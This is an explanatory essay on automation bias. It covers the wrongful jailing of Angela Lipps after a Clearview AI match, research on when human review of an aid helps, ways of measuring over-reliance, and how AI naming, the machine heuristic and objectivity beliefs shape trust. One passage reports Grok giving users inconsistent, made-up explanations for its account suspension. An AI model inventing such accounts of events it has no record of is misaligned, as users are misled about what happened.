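# Automation Bias and the Presentation of AI Systems as Authoritative Decision-Makers

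## What automation bias is, and when trusting a machine is reasonable

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other available information contradicts the output. Psychologists working on cockpit automation developed the idea in the 1990s. Researchers now study it in medicine, law, public administration and the everyday use of chatbots. It matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes.

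In a recent case, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a photo through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service with a database of billions of pictures from the internet, and got back the name of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. They passed the report to Fargo police. A Fargo detective compared surveillance images with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos and concluded from her features, build and hair that she was the thief, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Nobody contacted her before US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July. She spent more than five months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer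 produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the frauds.

Fargo's police chief disputed part of this account, saying that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI" (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, 2026), though it remains unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. By September 2026, she was suing the city and the detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

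The detective did check the match, but only for resemblance, which was what the software had searched for. A search through billions of faces will often find someone who looks like the suspect, whether or not the suspect is among them, so a second look at the same faces adds little. The bank records were a different kind of evidence, and they settled the matter. The detectives had also assumed that West Fargo's report drew on surveillance images, but IBTimes UK's *AI News* reported that it did not.

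### The terms

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as the Fargo police did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that scanning software left unmarked.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, especially when other tasks compete for attention. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that some researchers attribute the two to different causes, while others trace both to the same lapses of attention and judgment. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful in practice because a pilot who never looks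 at the gauge needs a different remedy from one who looks, sees that it contradicts the computer, and sides with the computer.

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when they know the algorithm does better. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, whatever the cause. Someone can over-rely because they were careless, because they had no way to check the advice, or because they thought it through carefully and still got it wrong.

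Skitka's report is subtitled "Decision Aid or Decision Maker?" A decision aid informs or advises a person, who then decides. Clearview is formally a decision aid, since police agencies must acknowledge that its results "are indicative and not definitive", according to Tom's Hardware. But a reviewer who accepts every output has, in practice, handed the decision to the system.

Authoritative framing, which presents a system as deciding by itself or deciding better than people, can have the same effect. The framing can come from the system's name ("suspect identification" instead of "photo search"), from a vendor's or employer's description of its role and accuracy, or from the way it presents results, such as giving a single confident answer instead of a ranked list with probabilities. West Fargo's police later said that Clearview had "identified a potential suspect with similar features to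 Angela Lipps". They could have described the same result as a photo of a woman who looked similar.

### From Bainbridge to Mosier and Skitka

Concern about the human checker predates the term "automation bias". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical production, where operators supervise automatic controls. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

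Taking over from an automated system and monitoring it are both harder than they look. Manual skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may take over and make the process swing around its target, as a novice would. Operators also have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. They lack an up-to-date sense of the plant's condition, which manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to acquire. Monitoring is hard because even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

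Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. Managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has little reason to trust their own opinion over the computer's when the two differ.

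That argument attributes the problem to the design of the job, but Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked together on cockpit automation in the 1990s, attributed part of it to how people use evidence. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The person has working instruments in view and knows how to read them, but relies on the machine's message instead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) retains the core of this definition, describing users who rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information".

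### When following the machine is the better policy

Shortcuts often work. In one of Skitka's experiments, people with an automated aid missed more of the events that it failed to flag than people without one, yet they got more right overall. Whether a person should review an aid's advice or simply follow it depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *u* the share of its right advice that the person rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong advice that the person corrects. The two together are then right in this share of cases:

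joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the aid's right answers that the reviewer keeps, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who always follows the aid has *u* = 0 and *c* = 0, and so scores *a*.

If an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, a reviewer who accepts every answer gets 90 right. A reviewer who corrects 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrides 5 of the 90 right answers gets 85 + 6 = 91. With 12 wrong overrides instead of 5, the total drops to 78 + 6 = 84, six fewer than by accepting every answer, even though the reviewer still caught most of the aid's errors.

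Review therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *au*. As the aid improves there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. Here is how the first reviewer, with *c* at 60% and *u* at about 5.6%, would fare with aids of different quality:

| Aid's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Joint accuracy | Change from obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
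| 70% | 18 | 3.9 | 84.1% | +14.1 points |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 91% | +1 point |
| 99% | 0.6 | 5.5 | 94.1% | −4.9 points |

The break-even point is an aid with accuracy *c*/(*c* + *u*), here about 91.5%. Above that, this reviewer makes the results worse.

In practice, a reviewer's *c* and *u* change as the machine improves. Bainbridge's account of fading skill is a reason to expect *c* to fall. Effort also matters, and Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Checking can also interfere with other work. Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse with computer aiding because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

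The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often are not. The Fargo detective's acceptance of a bad lead put an innocent woman in jail, while wrongly rejecting a good one would have lost the police time and perhaps a suspect. Suppose one uncorrected error does as much harm as *k* wrong overrides. The condition for useful review becomes *k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *au*, and the reviewer in the table is useful even with the 99% aid once *k* exceeds about nine. High accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to drop human review where a false positive deprives someone of their liberty.

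An aid's average accuracy is an even weaker guide to whether to trust it once a person has other evidence about the case at hand. If an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a gauge that errs independently of it is right 99% of the time, then when they disagree the odds favour the gauge by eleven to one (0.1 × 0.99 against 0.9 × 0.01). If the other evidence is instead a tired reviewer's hunch that is right 80% of the time, the odds favour the aid by more than two to one (0.9 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.8). Deferring to the aid is a mistake in the first case and reasonable in the second, but an observer who saw only the final answers could not tell the two cases apart. Skitka's experiment removed this ambiguity because participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so they had no good reason to follow the aid against the gauges.

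### How to measure reliance

A high rate of agreement between people and machines does not by itself show automation bias. If a person and an aid are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 cases in 100 even if neither sees the other's answers. The rate at which people follow advice also doesn't show how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that each rate is compatible with a range of accuracies. Suppose an aid is right in 20 of 30 yes-or-no cases and a person follows it in 20. The person will get all 30 right if the 10 overrides fall on the aid's 10 errors, but only 10 right if the overrides all fall on the aid's correct answers.

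Researchers usually measure reliance by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice, then looking only at cases where the two differ, because when they match, nobody can tell which one the person followed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these disagreements into four outcomes. A person who was right at first either keeps that answer or switches to the wrong advice, and a person who was wrong at first either switches to the right advice or rejects it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns such disagreements into rates. Over-reliance is the fraction of wrong-advice cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance is the fraction of right-advice cases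 in which the person does not switch.

An invented example shows how far rates of agreement, under-reliance and over-reliance can diverge. A reviewer working alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an aid gets 90 right. They disagree on 24 cases; the aid is right on 17 of them and the reviewer on 7. After seeing the advice, the reviewer switches to the aid's answer in 15 of the 17 cases where the aid is right and 5 of the 7 where it is wrong. Final agreement is 96%, but this overstates the reviewer's deference, because 76 of those 96 agreements existed before the reviewer saw any advice. When the two disagreed, the reviewer rejected correct advice in 2 of 17 cases, an under-reliance rate of 12%, and accepted wrong advice in 5 of 7, an over-reliance rate of 71%. The over-reliance rate is the more worrying figure, because the reviewer gave up most of the correct answers that the aid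 lacked. The reviewer ends with 90 correct answers, no more than the aid alone.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found half a dozen measures in common use, with 16 studies reporting the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reporting some form of over-reliance. When the person and the aid both start out wrong and the answer stays wrong, an older scheme counts the case as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves it out because the advice changed nothing. The invented example has three such cases, and including them raises over-reliance from 5 in 7 to 8 in 10. Questionnaires about trust can't replace either count, because people may distrust a system and still have to use it.

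Omission errors need another method. When the machine gives no advice, people cannot switch to it, so researchers have to compare people who have the aid with people who face the same events without it, as Skitka did. That comparison is impossible for commission errors because an unaided group has no advice to follow, so Skitka gave participants reliable gauges that contradicted the aid. The number of errors still does not show why people made them. Some people may never look at the contrary evidence, while others see it and discount it, and Skitka ran further studies to distinguish the two.

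The Lipps case allows none of these comparisons. The detective had no opinion about Lipps before the match arrived, and nobody knows how the detective would have responded to a bank clerk's tip that the woman in the video looked like her.

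## How a system's name and description change trust in it

People usually hear a system's name before they see what it does. A hospital can introduce the same software as an algorithm, a decision aid or an artificial intelligence, and the vendor can add that it learns, reasons or outperforms specialists. Researchers test whether such wording affects trust by giving different groups the same system, or the same short description of one, under different names. If the groups respond differently, the wording is the likely cause.

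A system's name could change what people believe it can do, how much they say they trust it, or how often they follow its advice, and one of these can change without the others. A doctor may think "artificial intelligence" sounds impressive and still ignore the software's suggestions. Most experiments on naming record what people say, so they don't directly measure automation bias, which is a behavior.

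### Ten names for an automated decision-maker

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, compared ten terms for systems that make decisions. In the first of two studies, 397 participants thought "artificial intelligence" more competent and more humanlike than systems given most of the other names, and more complex than an "algorithm" or an "automated system". But the name made no difference when they were asked whether the systems would do better than people at 13 tasks. Participants apparently thought of AI as capable in general without concluding that it would beat a person at a particular job.

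In the second study, 622 people read short scenarios in which a system made a decision. They trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence", and judged it fairer, though the effects varied with the task (Lee's study of task types, in the next section, may help explain why). So a name that suggests competence does not always win trust. Two explanations would fit the ratings. People may expect a human-like system to have human failings, or "artificial intelligence" may remind them of alarming news stories while "statistical model" sounds like something an expert has checked.

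Every scenario described the system as deciding "autonomously without human intervention". This kept the comparison between names fair, but Langer and colleagues therefore did not test the effect of autonomy. Their results cannot show whether people would trust a system more, or check it less, when told that it decides instead of advising, which is a large part of authoritative framing. The phrase may also have weakened the effect of the names, since readers who already know that a system acts alone have less to infer from its name.

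If names affect trust, studies that use different words for the same technology may get different results for that reason alone. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, suspect this happened in two studies of automated hiring. People preferred a human manager to a system described as an "algorithm" in one study, but preferred the system when it was described as "AI" in the other. The word may have contributed, but Langer and colleagues found the opposite difference, with "algorithm" ahead of "artificial intelligence", so the hiring studies probably differed in something else as well.

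### Human-like product descriptions

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whole descriptions instead of single terms. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each. The human-like pitch used words for thinking ("know", "decide"), independent action ("monitor", "choose"), biology ("neural") or conversation ("tell", "ask"). The plain pitch avoided such words, for example by replacing "powered by artificial intelligence" with "powered by automatic pattern matching".

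Each participant saw a pair of products, one described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, with the wording assigned at random. They then chose which product they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both. The two studies had 954 participants in total, and the second study used each kind of human-like wording for different products than the first. The table shows the share of people who chose the product with the human-like description when asked about personal trust, calculated from the published counts.

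| Type of product | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 57% | 54% |
| Personal assistants | 56% | 56% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 52% | 49% |
| Drones | 43% | 50% |
| Legal recommendations | 47% | 50% |
| Health diagnosis | 48% | 52% |
| Tutoring | 52% | 47% |
| Shopping | 51% | 53% |

People chose the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. Treating the choices as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49.6% to 52.4%, which is consistent with at most a small average effect. Recommender systems and personal assistants were the exceptions, with the human-like pitch chosen about 56% of the time for each across the two studies. With eight pairs and two questions, chance would produce about one "significant" result, but these two results were stronger than one would expect from chance (p = .004 for each). In the first study, people leaned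 towards the plain pitch for drones.

A forced choice between fictitious products is a good way to detect whether wording affects a decision. Assigning the wordings at random keeps differences in the products' appeal from favouring either wording. In the first study, about four in five people preferred one shopping app, Shoppr, to its rival. This did not favour either wording, because Shoppr appeared in both, but it left little room for the wording to affect choices in that pair.

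The method also does not show how much people trust either product. Participants had to pick one even if they would use neither, and in their comments they often described their choice as the lesser of two evils. Because the products did not exist, the study could not observe whether people would accept bad advice from them or fail to check it. The result is evidence against the idea that pitching a product as human-like makes people in general prefer it, but it does not show whether customers who have heard such language for a year check the product's output less.

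The plain descriptions used by Inie and colleagues had problems of their own. The email assistant still had a person's name, Cameron. Some participants did not realise that "automatic pattern matching" was AI, and one wrote of trusting Cameron with data "more than any AI". Another expected a legal system to be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, but the plain description had only renamed them "weighted networks".

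### When people take the advice

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, measured how a system's name affected people's preference for it and how closely they followed its advice. The tasks were predicting stock prices, which has an objective answer, and measuring romantic attraction, which is subjective. In the first study, 115 people chose between human advice and AI systems with various names. In the second, 568 people received advice labelled with one of several names. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed the "algorithm's" advice more closely, whichever task they had.

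The researchers measured advice-taking by the Weight of Advice, which compares how far people move with how far the advice would have taken them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a share will close at $100, hears a forecast of $140 and settles on $120 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

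The measure shows how much influence the advice had, but moving halfway towards a wrong forecast scores the same as moving halfway towards a right one. This matters for automation bias because a name that increases over-reliance can also increase accuracy. Suppose a reviewer and an aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases and the aid is right in 70 of them. If a grander name makes the reviewer switch to the aid's answer 20 percentage points more often, whether the aid is right or wrong, the reviewer gains 14 right answers and loses 6 through over-reliance. If the aid is right in only 30 of the cases, the reviewer loses a net 8 right answers from the same change in behaviour.

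"Chatbot" is arguably the more human-like name because it suggests conversation, so the result runs against common advice to companies. Chacon had suggested in 2024 that more human-like names could make people accept algorithms more readily. In a year of Twitter posts, net positive sentiment was 54% for "machine learning", 42% for "artificial intelligence", 15% for "algorithm" and 6% for "chatbot". The order of the last two matches the later experiment. But "artificial intelligence" scored far above "algorithm" on Twitter and below it in the scenarios used by Langer and colleagues. This may be because people posting about AI are thinking of a product launch, while people reading a scenario have to imagine a machine making a decision.

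Beliefs about AI can affect people even when the AI gives them no advice. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) applies the medical idea of a placebo, a treatment that works through the patient's expectations, to software. Villa and colleagues (2023) found that people took more risks when they expected their mental abilities to be enhanced. According to *AI enhances our performance* (2023), the placebo effect persists even when the AI is described negatively. If this holds more widely, vendors cannot count on a modest description to lower users' existing expectations.

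Describing a system as autonomous can also put people off. People choosing whether to delegate a decision to an algorithm or a human weigh how much say they would keep against the benefits, and the balance differs between financial and romantic decisions. Presenting a system as the decision-maker might therefore make fewer people willing to use it, while those who do use it might check it less. A survey of the general public could detect the first effect and miss the second. In many workplaces, the employer chooses the system, and staff who dislike it cannot opt out.

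### After the system makes a mistake

Candrian and Scherer studied how a system's description affects trust after the system fails. In their first study, 286 people forecast students' first-year grades over 12 rounds with a system's help. Half heard that this was an "algorithmic" system, which follows fixed rules, and half that it was an "AI" system, which learns from data. Both groups received the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in round six, when the forecast was off by more than 20%. After the error, confidence in the "AI" averaged 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 57 for the "algorithm". Confidence in the "AI" also recovered faster over the next six rounds, by about 2.4 points a round compared with 1.6.

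Candrian and Scherer explain this with attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an event. After a failure, people ask whether the cause is lasting or temporary. Participants rated the "algorithm" as more likely to repeat its mistake, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and those who expected a repeat were less satisfied with the system.

That is a sensible inference from what they had heard, since a system that learns may correct itself and one with fixed rules will not. But the description misled them, because the two groups' forecasts were identical. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of claiming that a system learns than about the effect of the label "AI", because participants never received the label without that claim.

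In a second study, 657 people forecast stock and cryptocurrency prices and could revise their forecasts after seeing the system's, but the main outcome was still the confidence they reported. The gap after the error was smaller, 67 against 63. Candrian and Scherer had predicted that it would shrink for cryptocurrencies, because people excuse failure at a harder task, and they report that it disappeared. But the gap did not differ significantly between the two tasks (p = .12), so the evidence that task difficulty mattered is weak. In a third study, explaining the error to people closed the gap.

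Other researchers have tried to counter algorithm aversion by looking for descriptions that would make people more forgiving of an algorithm's errors. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) proposed that people trust and rely on an algorithm more when they think it can learn from its errors. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants on whether people react differently to an algorithm's errors when using one is the conventional way to do the job. Such wording helps when the system is better than the person, but when the system is worse or does not learn from its errors, it makes users less suspicious than they should be.

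### Does AI vocabulary mislead?

People have argued about the field's vocabulary since it was named. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recounts that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, and to distinguish the project from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. A year later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing". The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote, in a post that Language Log quoted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), that there would be "many fewer myths to contend with" if that name had stuck. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND. He advised them to name it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

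LaCroix and colleagues argue that words such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "agent" have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. The public hears the everyday meaning, which helps sell products and raise funds, but a speaker can fall back on the technical one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". The misunderstanding must be foreseeable, but the speaker need not intend to deceive.

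One example is the 2022 paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The title describes the method as one that "Elicits Reasoning", but the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Similarly, "agent" in everyday speech means someone who acts on intentions, while many AI agents are language models in a loop that call software tools until they meet a stopping condition.

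According to LaCroix and colleagues, such language encourages people to defer to automated outputs and hides the human choices behind them. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, make a similar case in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. Their example shows how a wrong picture of a system can lead people to rely on the wrong source. When X suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok, users asked Grok why and got inconsistent explanations. Elon Musk then posted that Grok did not know the reason. A person might remember why they had lost an account, but Grok could produce text in the style of an explanation without any record of the event.

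The experiments support part of this argument. Langer and colleagues showed that the term "artificial intelligence" suggests competence and human-likeness, as the critics say. The evidence that these impressions increase trust is much weaker. People trusted an "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", human-like pitches barely changed the choice between products, and people followed a "chatbot" less than an "algorithm". Only Candrian and Scherer found an advantage for "AI", and they had paired the term with a technical rather than human-like claim about learning.

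Even so, Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, state flatly that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". They do not mention the result of the 2024 experiment with the fictitious products, though both had worked on it.

The critics could answer that swapping a word in a survey is a poor test, because people have read years of headlines about AI and a plainly worded 80-word pitch cannot undo their effect. Some indirect evidence supports this view. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), whom LaCroix and colleagues and Bender and Inie both cite, found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and more likely to see it as magical. This correlation does not show that the vocabulary caused the ignorance. The experiments also did not test effects on investors. Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that startups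 in the "AI" business raise 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology companies, although they may differ in more than the label.

A harder problem for LaCroix and colleagues is that their argument does not predict over-reliance in particular. They blame the same vocabulary for both hype and panic. A word that frightens people may mislead them as much as one that impresses them, so the low trust in "artificial intelligence" does not refute the argument. But misleading vocabulary could then produce under-reliance as easily as over-reliance, and only an experiment that measures both kinds of error could show which it produces in a given setting.

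Better words are also hard to find. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs", which is clear and keeps the meaning. LaCroix and colleagues' table of literal substitutes replaces "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution". But they explain elsewhere that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence given its training distribution, which conflicts with that substitute. "False statement" would be plainer and more accurate than either term. Technical words can also reassure people for no good reason, as they did the participants who thought "pattern matching" was safer than AI.

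The case against human-like language also depends partly on how capable the systems are. In January 2026, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji wrote that the evidence did not support the industry's claims of capability, but that judgment can become outdated within months. Their objection that human-like language draws attention away from the developers does not depend on capability, because a company is responsible for its product however well it works.

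### The dispute over "Autopilot"

Tesla's "Autopilot" can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Regulators have objected that the name suggests a car that drives itself. Aircraft autopilots also need supervision, so the word is accurate for anyone who knows how pilots use them. But pilots learn the equipment's limits in training, whereas a car buyer may have little more to go on than the name, the advertising and a manual. Even training is not complete protection, since psychologists first studied automation bias in cockpits.

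This is the two-level pattern that LaCroix and colleagues describe, with an expert meaning and a popular one, but here the popular misunderstanding is about which tasks the car does and which the driver must do. A driver who thinks the car drives rather badly but believes that watching the road is its job is in more danger than one who thinks it drives superbly but knows they must still watch, even though the second driver would report more trust. Neither trust ratings nor a forced choice between products would detect this misunderstanding.

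A better test would give drivers the same car and instructions but vary the system's name, ask them what they think they have to do, and record where they look and how quickly they take over. It would need to run for weeks, because a name is likely to matter most at the start, when drivers have no other evidence. After a month of uneventful journeys, they have their own experience to go on, and drivers who almost never have to take over can learn to stop watching, whatever the system is called.

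## Why a machine's output looks objective

Names and descriptions of AI systems add to beliefs that people already hold about machines. Many people believe machines are objective, which may lead them to accept a claim from a computer that they would question from a colleague. But "objective" can mean at least four things, and a machine can be objective in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "objective"

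A program that rates job applications from one to five stars is consistent if the same application always gets the same rating. It is free of motive if nothing like dislike, ambition or a favour owed affects the rating. It is accurate if the applicants with the most stars would do the job best. It is fair if it does not disadvantage applicants because of their sex, race or membership of some other group.

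A program can be consistent and free of motive without being accurate or fair. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It follows its rules exactly but could still discriminate against people of colour or predict badly. High overall accuracy does not guarantee fairness either. If 90% of applicants belong to a majority group, and the program correctly judges 98% of the majority but only 68% of the minority, it is right about 95% of all applicants but wrong about almost a third of the minority.

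A program's consistency and lack of personal interest are much easier to confirm than its accuracy and fairness. Anyone can enter an application twice and compare the ratings, and a program obviously has no relatives to favor. To check accuracy, an employer would have to find out how the rejected applicants would have performed. To check fairness, it would have to compare results across groups and decide which differences matter.

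People often infer that a machine is impartial because it follows rules. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked people why they thought an algorithm's decision was fair. One answered that it was "merely following a set of instructions. It has no bias." Another reasoned that a machine was assigning the work by rules, "so all employees should be treated the same way".

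Fixed rules prevent unfairness caused by favouritism or a manager's bad mood. But a program can learn an unfair rule from past decisions and then apply it to everyone, whereas a prejudiced manager's colleagues may not share the same prejudices.

### Trust in rules and numbers

People valued impersonal procedures long before computers. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison wrote in 1992 about "mechanical objectivity", the ideal of producing a result by standard rules, without personal judgment. As Schenk recounts, scientists pursued this ideal through photography, and the historian Theodore Porter found it in modern accounting. The sociologist Max Weber had earlier argued that bureaucracies owe their legitimacy to applying the same rules to everyone.

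On this view, people trust numbers and fixed procedures because these leave officials less discretion. This is a good reason to trust them where the main danger is a corrupt or biased official, since even a crude rule may be better than bribery. But limiting discretion does not help if the rule itself is wrong. Porter also recognised that no procedure is completely impersonal, because somebody still has to decide what to count.

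Schenk asked 793 Swiss university students how acceptable they found an AI that decides whether to convict someone of a minor assault. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision on the same events and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Consistency raised the AI's acceptability by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, although an AI can be consistently wrong, for example by convicting every defendant. Empathy raised it by 0.45 points, so the students wanted a court to do more than apply rules strictly.

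### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, explains this trust with the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are accurate, impartial and free of motives. It can come to mind when people notice that they are dealing with a machine. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, quotes a version for news: "if a machine chose the story, then it must be objective in its selection". The heuristic treats a machine's lack of motives as a sign that it is accurate and fair, which it may not be.

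If Sundar is right, a machine's presence should mainly affect people who already hold this belief. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested this with 160 people who booked flights through an online agent. People were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human agent, but only if they held the belief, according to Penn State. Sundar suggested that people trust machines not to gossip, and warned that whoever runs the machine could exploit this trust. The result fits the theory, but the experiment concerned privacy, and people who hold the belief may differ from others in other ways.

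Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, surveyed 1,129 people to develop a seven-item scale that measures the machine heuristic. They also identified six groups of words that people associate with machines, summarised as expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" and "rigid" can describe the same behaviour, such as refusing to make exceptions. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. In their study of online content moderation, people who distrusted other humans tended to favour machines. Some trust in machines may therefore come from distrust of people.

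### How people judge algorithms that discriminate

Amazon once developed a recruiting program that marked down applications with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues adapted the case for experiments in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). Participants read that a company hired almost no women because its first screener, either an algorithm or a human resources (HR) specialist, systematically gave women lower ratings. The table gives average responses on scales from 0 to 100. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of responses. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

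| Response | HR specialist | Algorithm | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener was objective | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| The screener was prejudiced | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| The screener discriminated | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| The company is legally liable | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 230 people, the fourth from one with 770, and the last from one with 225 men.

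Most of these differences could come from sound reasoning. The statements about objectivity described the screener as data-driven, reliant on facts and unaffected by personal opinions, all of which can be true of an unfair program. Software does not dislike women, so weaker outrage can be reasonable, and Bigman and colleagues do not call it irrational. The liability question was about intentional discrimination, so it was reasonable to consider intent.

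The lower rating for discrimination is harder to defend. Two of the three statements used to measure it were that the screener treated people differently by gender and that it treated men and women differently. The facts on both points were the same in the two stories, so participants apparently let the machine's lack of motive affect their judgment of what it had done.

The effect on outrage is probably modest. It was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Five replications produced effects between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest was in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the effect was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

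The developer's reputation also affected people's outrage at discrimination. In a study of 783 people, applicants were treated the same way in every version of the scenario. Outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.85 when a man had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. It averaged 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for its hostility to women, and 4.96 when the company was founded by women and paid men and women equally.

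Participants in all these experiments knew that discrimination had occurred. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) examined whether people would recognise it in the first place when a decision produced unequal results. They reported that people expect algorithms to treat everyone more equally than humans do, and are therefore less likely to see algorithmic decisions as biased. Members of stigmatised groups shared this expectation. The expectation also made people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination. The link with stereotypes makes sense because, if people believe the process was impartial, unequal results seem to reflect a real difference between the groups. Across seven studies in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) also found that people assume algorithms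 discriminate less than humans.

Bigman and colleagues did not find the effect on stereotypes. Their participants were equally unlikely to agree that men are statistically better at maths whether the screener was human or not, with averages of about 20 out of 100. But they had just read that the screener was at fault, so they did not need a stereotype to explain the result, whereas people in a real workplace often see only the result.

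People may also miss a pattern of bias in a machine's output. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), 76 of 130 people who worked with a biased hiring algorithm did not notice the bias. As a group, the 130 still rated it less fair and objective than other participants rated an unbiased version, but their attitudes to algorithms in general were no worse. The study had no biased human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that people overlook bias more often when it comes from a machine.

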